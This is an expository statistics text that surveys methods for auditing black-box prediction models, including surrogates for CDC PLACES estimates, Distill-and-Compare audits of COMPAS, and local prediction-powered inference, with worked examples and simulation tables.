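Sometimes the only evidence about a model is its existing outputs. In *Geographically Weighted Surrogate Models for Rapid Small-Area Chronic Disease Estimation*, Gupta, Péter and colleagues (2026) work with PLACES, a set of US county health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The estimates come from a statistical model fitted to a national survey and appear about two years after the survey. The researchers wanted a substitute to use during that delay.

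They fitted several models to the 2021 estimates for ten conditions. The inputs were seven county characteristics, such as poverty and education, plus estimated rates of smoking and obesity. Without refitting the models, they then entered characteristics for later years and compared the predictions with the PLACES estimates for 2022 and 2023. Geographically weighted regression, which gives nearby counties more weight in each local fit, had an average correlation of 0.90 with PLACES and an average error of 1.07 percentage points. Ordinary regression had an average correlation of 0.79 and an average error of 1.42 points.

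Local fitting helped most for depression and asthma and hardly at all for stroke and heart disease. Gupta and colleagues suggest that regional differences in care and environment may explain this. They also point out that PLACES uses a linear model, which a local linear surrogate may be well suited to copy. We can't tell from the log whether a regional pattern exists in the disease itself or was introduced by PLACES.

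For that, they needed outcomes, and they found usable survey estimates for counties in only one state, Arkansas. The correlations with those survey estimates were:

| Condition | PLACES | Six surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease (COPD) | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Heart disease | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Asthma | 0.01 | −0.12 to 0.00 |

Nationally, the surrogates had an average correlation with PLACES of 0.93 for heart disease and 0.67 for asthma. A user could not have predicted the low correlations in Arkansas from either figure. Those correlations may be low partly because the county surveys used as the benchmark are noisy, but the asthma estimates have no visible support there. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates inherit the biases of PLACES.

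The county characteristics are also not the survey data that PLACES is based on. A coefficient for poverty shows how the published estimates differ between poorer and richer counties, which may not be how the PLACES model uses poverty.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

A log is much more useful when it also records the real outcomes. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audited risk scores that they could not query, using datasets with the scores, the outcomes and at least some of the inputs. They fitted one transparent model, called the mimic model, to the scores and another of the same form to the outcomes. Each model adds up one curve per input, and some versions add terms for pairs of inputs. If the two models' curves for an input differ by more than chance would explain, the score may depend on that input differently than the outcomes do.

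The curves must be on the same scale. Two of the four scores did not rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, so Tan and colleagues transformed those two so that they did. The transformation also removes any general tendency to overstate or understate risk, which leaves only errors tied to particular inputs.

They first tried the method on two scores they knew something about. The first was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object and one each for two other circumstances. From 126,457 stops with 40 inputs, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. The second was a Chicago police score for involvement in shootings. The police had released 16 inputs and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, which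 included race and sex, but the outcome model's were not.

The main case was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Tan and colleagues used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida, with both scores and outcomes for fewer than 7,000 people. They found that:

- The two curves for the number of prior offences largely agreed.
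- For age, they agreed between 20 and 70. At 18 and 19, the scores were low although reoffending appeared to be highest.
- The scores were higher for African Americans, and lower for white defendants, than the outcomes warranted.
- They were too high for women and too low for men.

Several of these findings are based on few people. Only 3% of cases were aged 18 to 20, and 0.5% were over 70. Tan and colleagues note that the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, so the comparison of racial groups could understate the problem.

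The fourth score came from Lending Club, a company that arranges loans between individuals. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the US housing crisis, than for later loans. The mimic model showed a much smaller effect, perhaps because the company updated its score slowly.

All these models are global. The age curve can have different slopes at 19 and 40, but unless the model includes pair terms, its slope at 19 is the same for a first offender as for someone with ten prior offences. A local version would convert the scores to probabilities, then fit two weighted regressions around a given person, one to those probabilities and one to the outcomes. This is equivalent to the residual check described earlier. This method would need many similar people, and the Broward data contain few for most combinations of inputs.

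### Missing inputs

The auditors may lack inputs that the score uses, and Tan and colleagues propose a test for this. If a missing input affects the score and also predicts the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should both make larger errors on the same people, so their errors should be positively correlated. The 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, while for the other three scores it included zero or came very close.

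An additive model that misses the same interaction in both the scores and the outcomes could also produce correlated errors, but missing inputs are the likelier explanation for COMPAS. No mimic model, not even a random forest, had a typical error clearly below 2 on the ten-point scale. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1, so a shortage of cases wasn't the main problem. The test can't detect a missing input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, which may be the kind an auditor most wants to find.

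In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) consider such reconstructions of COMPAS invalid. COMPAS uses 137 questionnaire items, and the available data lack all 12 about work and education and all 10 about substance abuse. If the missing answers vary with age, the mimic model's age curve includes their effect.

Rudin and colleagues instead rely on the scores having no noise. At each age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history and the least risky answers to everything else, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the contribution of age alone. That edge is curved, although the documentation describes the contribution as linear. The general score falls by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. This reasoning requires at least one such low-risk person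 at most ages, which they could check only for the items they had.

The two reconstructions differ on the youngest defendants. In the mimic model, being 18 or 19 is associated with a low score, but in the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, age adds most to the score for the youngest people. Missing answers or the small number of teenagers in the data could explain the difference.

The objection is a strong one if the question is how COMPAS uses age, but it is weaker if the question is how scores compare with outcomes. When inputs are missing, the mimic model estimates the average score among people who share the available inputs, and the outcome model estimates their average rate of reoffending. An auditor can still find that a group gets higher scores than its outcomes warrant, even without knowing which questionnaire item is responsible.

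### Later audits

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes this comparison more local. It also needs only inputs, outcomes and existing predictions. A random forest trained on the outcomes groups similar cases into "pockets". The method then uses a separate sample to measure the average of prediction minus outcome in each pocket, with intervals that account for testing many pockets at once.

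They applied it to a commercial score that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, after converting the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The data were synthetic, generated from real records. The converted score looked accurate overall, with an average of 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, about a third of all patients, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high for the four healthier groups. The converted score therefore rises too slowly from healthy to sick patients, and a surrogate fitted to it across that range would tend to have slopes that are too flat.

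In an exploratory audit of APACHE IVa, a score for intensive-care patients, Modenesi and colleagues found that the score predicted 11.0% mortality, while 8.1% of patients died. In the low-risk subgroup, which held half of the patients, it predicted 5.4% mortality, more than twice the observed 2.4%. They detected no error in a moderate-risk subgroup.

These are errors in the predicted values, averaged over a pocket, so they can be zero even when the slope is wrong, if the model predicts too much at one end of the pocket and too little at the other. The method also skips pockets with fewer than 100 cases or, for yes-or-no outcomes, fewer than ten predicted events or ten predicted non-events. It left one intensive-care pocket untested because a single hospital supplied more than a fifth of the patients in it. In simulations where the model's errors followed an input unrelated to the outcome,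 the audit located them less well than a grouping based on the errors themselves.

The choice of outcome matters too. The care score was originally built to predict costs, and it did so roughly accurately for both Black and white patients. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the score understated their need for care. An auditor with unlimited queries and complete cost records, but no health records, could not have found this.

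## Estimators that combine outcomes and model outputs

An analyst who has some outcomes and can also query f̂ can use both through prediction-powered inference, rather than choosing between a local regression and a surrogate. The method averages the model's outputs over many unlabelled cases, then uses the labelled cases to estimate and remove the error in those outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for quantities that describe a whole population, such as an average or a regression coefficient. Others have since adapted it to a neighbourhood.

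### Correcting an average

Suppose we want the average sale price of the houses in a suburb. We have prices for n of them and only the characteristics of N others. The steps are:

1. Average f̂ over the N unlabelled houses.
2. Average the residual, y − f̂(x), over the n labelled houses.
3. Add the two averages.

If f̂ overprices houses by $20,000 on average, the first average is about $20,000 too high and the second is about −$20,000, so the error cancels. The expected sum is the true average price however bad f̂ is. Its variance is

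Var(f̂)/N + Var(y − f̂)/n

while the variance of the average outcome alone is Var(y)/n. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator.

For example, a neighbourhood might contain 50 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled cases, all with equal weight in the local mean. The outcomes might have a variance of 1 and the model outputs a variance of 0.8.

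| Estimate | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 1/50 | 0.141 |
| Combined, residual variance 0.2 | 0.2/50 + 0.8/5,000 | 0.064 |
| Combined, residual variance 1.5 | 1.5/50 + 0.8/5,000 | 0.174 |

When the residual variance is 0.2, the combined estimator is as precise as one that uses 240 outcomes alone. At 1.5, it is less precise than an estimator that ignores f̂, because subtracting f̂'s outputs adds more variation than it removes.

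*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) deals with this by multiplying the outputs by a weight λ in both averages. The best weight is Cov(y, f̂)/((1 + n/N)Var(f̂)). For the bad model it is about 0.19, which lowers the standard error to 0.139. For the good model it is 0.99, so the weighting has almost no effect.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from outcomes alone, holds only in large samples, because the analyst has to estimate λ from the same few outcomes. For normally distributed data and unlimited unlabelled cases, the method helps only if the correlation between outcomes and outputs exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labelled cases. If the analyst estimates λ on one half of the labelled cases and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2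 − 2). With 50 labelled cases, the thresholds are 0.14 and 0.21. The bad model's correlation is 0.17, so using its outputs would help slightly without the split and hurt slightly with it.

More seriously, the version without the split understates its uncertainty. In an experiment with predicted protein structures and 20 labelled cases, its intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, even though the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth.

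### The local versions

Gu and Xia (2024), in *Local Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply the correction to local linear regression. They fit one plane to the outputs at the unlabelled cases and another to the residuals at the labelled cases, both centred on x₀ with the same width, and add the coefficients:

(Z̃ᵀW̃Z̃)⁻¹Z̃ᵀW̃f̃ + (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀW(y − f)

Here f is the column of model outputs at the labelled cases, and a tilde marks the corresponding quantity for the unlabelled cases. The first term is a surrogate fitted to the model's outputs at real inputs. The second term is the residual check described earlier, used here to correct the slope rather than only test it.

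For the five houses in Elmhurst, the surrogate's slope of $1,380 plus the residual slope of $1,000 equals the local regression's slope of $2,380, so f̂ has no effect on the estimate. It affects the estimate only when the surrogate is also fitted to other houses, such as the thousands that haven't sold recently but whose characteristics are in public records.

Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, estimate the height m(x₀) with a weighted average instead of a plane:

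[ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) + (1/N) Σᵤ wᵤ f̂(x̃ᵤ) ] / [ (1/N) Σᵤ wᵤ ]

where i runs over labelled cases and u over unlabelled ones. They learn the weights from the unlabelled inputs and choose the width without looking at any outcomes. A second version also estimates a λ for each x₀.

### Bias and noise that remain

If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, the fits to f̂ in the two terms cancel on average, leaving the fit to m at width h. This removes the black box's bias but not the bias from the width. Gu and Xia prove that the leading term of the remaining bias is the same as in ordinary local regression. In the earlier example, where sales lay mostly to one side of the Elmhurst house, the combined slope would also be about $200 too low.

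The correction can't remove noise in the outcomes either. At given inputs, y and y − f̂(x) contain the same noise, and the local fit gives both the same weights, so the standard error of a slope doesn't change. Using f̂ can remove the error that depends on which inputs happened to be in the labelled sample. That error is large when a curved m is estimated from a few scattered cases, and small when the neighbourhood is narrow and contains many cases. Gu and Xia also prove that the combined estimates have a smaller covariance matrix if f̂ is accurate and smooth, but by this argument the advantage should shrink as the neighbourhood narrows.

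Local averages benefit more, because variation in m within the neighbourhood adds to their error. Under the assumptions used earlier for BELLA, m accounts for 72% of the variation in prices within 30 square metres of x₀ and 23% within 10. Even a perfect f̂ with unlimited unlabelled houses would therefore cut the standard error of the local average by 47% in the wider neighbourhood and 12% in the narrower one.

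One way round this limit is to use an f̂ with inputs that the local fit leaves out. Such a model can predict some of what the local fit treats as noise, so the residuals can vary less than the outcomes however narrow the neighbourhood is.

### Simulations

Gu and Xia simulated ten normally distributed inputs, of which three had nonlinear effects, four had linear effects and three had no effect. They trained XGBoost on 100,000 cases, then applied the combined estimator to 10,000 other labelled cases and a million unlabelled ones. Across 1,000 target points, the combined estimator reduced the mean squared error of the fitted value by 62%. For slopes, the reduction was 21–40% for the inputs with nonlinear effects and 70–80% for those with linear effects.

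These gains are large partly because the neighbourhoods contained almost no labelled cases. By the formula used earlier for LIME's queries, the 10,000 labelled cases were equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted cases at a typical target point, and the unlabelled ones to about 170. An analyst who wanted only the height would have done better to use the black box f̂ directly, because its mean squared error was about 0.1, while the spread of the combined estimator's errors implies about 0.3. Estimating slopes is a better reason to combine outcomes and model outputs, since the gradient of a tree model is zero almost everywhere.

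Gu and Xia also checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the truth:

| Labelled / unlabelled cases | Standard error, outcomes alone | Standard error, combined | Coverage, outcomes alone | Coverage, combined | Combined, after bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 10,000 | 2.37 | 0.97 | 92.8% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 1.88 | 0.80 | 92.9% | 93.1% | 94.3% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 1.16 | 0.56 | 88.1% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
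| 1,000 / 100,000 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 88.2% | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| 2,000 / 200,000 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 86.8% | 91.1% | 93.2% |

The combination reduced the standard error by 45–59%, but its coverage before the bias correction was still below 95%. For both methods, coverage was lower in the three larger samples than in the two smaller ones. The bias from width probably explains this, because at a fixed width it stays the same as the sample grows, while the standard error shrinks. Subtracting the bias due to curvature brought coverage most of the way to 95%.

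Sui and colleagues used three inputs, 400 labelled cases and 10,000 unlabelled ones. Their f̂ was 90% m and 10% an unrelated wave. Averaged over 343 target points, the results were:

| | Outcomes alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Typical error | 0.355 | 0.290 |
| Width of interval | 1.287 | 1.111 |

The improvement is modest for such an accurate f̂ because the noise had a variance of 1, while m had a variance of only 0.79. Here too, f̂ alone would have been closer to the truth, with a typical error of about 0.2 at these points, according to the formulas that define f̂. But an analyst with real data wouldn't know that, and combining gives an interval that doesn't depend on f̂ being accurate.

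With 500 labelled cases and an f̂ that consisted only of the unrelated wave, the typical error was 0.320 using outcomes alone and 0.492 using the plain combination. The version that estimates λ had a typical error of 0.305 and gave f̂ an average weight of 0.08.

### Real data

Sui and colleagues used census data to estimate average income by age and sex for Californians aged 70 to 100, with samples of 300 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled people. An XGBoost model supplied the predictions. It also used other inputs, such as health insurance, so it could explain some of the variation among people of the same age and sex. Adding the predictions reduced the typical error for men from $7,220 to $6,480 and the average interval width from $25,930 to $22,800. For women, the error fell from $5,050 to $4,660. Coverage was about 94% with and without the predictions.

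They also predicted the number of comments on blog posts, on a logarithmic scale, from 280 inputs. The typical error and the interval width both fell by about 35%, and coverage was about 95%.

Since m is unknown for these datasets, Sui and colleagues used a smoothed average of all the available outcomes as the truth. The smoothing builds some of the bias from wide neighbourhoods into this target, so coverage of the target is a poor test for that bias. This matters most for the blog posts, because a neighbourhood in 280 dimensions has to be very wide to contain enough cases.

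Gu and Xia had less success improving accuracy. They used house sales from King County, Washington, with 10,000 to train XGBoost, 1,500 as labelled cases and 10,000 as unlabelled cases. With ten unlabelled cases per labelled case, the combined estimates were more stable than local regression's for over 90% of 97 test houses, but their average error was about the same. Gu and Xia suspect that XGBoost had too little training data. The comparison could also miss a modest improvement, because it measures error against a single noisy sale price for each house. On Indian air-quality data, the estimates became more stable at 70% of the target points, but the mean squared error fell at only 54% and rose at the rest.

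### Conditions for combining

As with the residual check, the labelled cases must not be ones used to train f̂. If f̂ reproduces its training outcomes, the correction is zero and the result is the surrogate, with all of f̂'s bias and a tiny standard error. Less severe overfitting causes a milder form of this problem. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) reports a simulation in which interval coverage fell as the model became more flexible.

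Analysts who have no other outcomes can use cross-fitting, which Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe as follows:

1. Split the labelled cases into, say, ten parts.
2. Train ten models, each on all the parts but one.
3. Compute each residual with the model that did not see that case.
4. Average the outputs of all ten models on the unlabelled cases.

*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that, if the fitted models converge as the data grow, the cross-fitted estimate behaves in large samples as if the analyst had fixed the model in advance. But cross-fitting requires training the model, so someone who can only query the valuation firm's f̂ needs sales that the firm did not use in training, such as later sales.

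The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same population. Houses that sell may differ from houses that don't, and f̂'s errors may differ between the two groups. In Gu and Xia's air-quality data, the unlabelled records had incomplete or inaccurate measurements. If instruments fail more often in heavy pollution, f̂'s errors on the two sets of records won't cancel. For the same reason, LIME's generated inputs can't replace unlabelled cases.

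Finally, there must be enough labelled cases near x₀, and unlabelled cases can't replace them.

### Sparse labelled cases

Like the residual check, the correction is subject to the curse of dimensionality. Sui and colleagues prove a limit for any method that uses only the labelled and unlabelled cases. If m has p derivatives, with p > d/2, the guaranteed mean squared error at x₀ can't shrink faster than n^(−1+d/(2p)), where n is the number of labelled cases. With three inputs and two derivatives, halving this bound takes 16 times as many labelled cases, however many unlabelled cases there are.

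A model trained on other data can beat this limit only to the extent that it is accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Black-Box Assisted Regression*, studies estimates that add a fitted correction to f̂. These estimates need no unlabelled cases. If f̂ has a typical error of δ, and that error is a function with β derivatives, the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee is of the order of the smaller of δ² and n^(−2β/(2β+d)). When δ² is smaller, there are too few outcomes to improve f̂ reliably.

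Zhou's simulations show both sides of this threshold:

| Inputs | Labelled cases | Error of f̂ alone | Error of corrected f̂ | Error without f̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.086 | 0.189 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.994 | 1.026 | 0.489 |

The entries are mean squared errors. In the first row, f̂ is perfect, so a correction can only add error. In the second row, the corrected model is better than either f̂ or the outcomes alone. In the last row, f̂ is poor, but 100 cases are too few to correct it in 20 dimensions, and using the outcomes alone would have been better.

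Zhou's remedy is to hold out some outcomes and apply the correction only if it improves predictions on them. This cut the error in the first row to 0.003 but left it at 1.007 in the last, because the only alternative to the corrected estimate is f̂ itself. The method in *Personalizing black-box models for nonparametric regression with minimax optimality* (Li and Zhang, 2026) can also ignore f̂. Before computing the residuals, it limits how far f̂ may depart from its value at x₀, and it uses held-out outcomes to choose the limit. At a limit of zero, the estimate is f̂(x₀) plus the local average of yᵢ − f̂(x₀), which equals the local average of the outcomes. Li and Zhang prove that, under mild conditions, their method converges at least as fast as an estimate from the outcomes alone.

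When the neighbourhood holds fewer labelled cases than the plane has coefficients, ZᵀWZ has no inverse and the residual fit fails. Gu and Xia avoid this by adding a small multiple of the unlabelled cases' matrix before inverting. The formula then always returns a number, but only the labelled cases contain information about the error in f̂. If none of them has weight, the correction is zero and the estimate equals the surrogate's.
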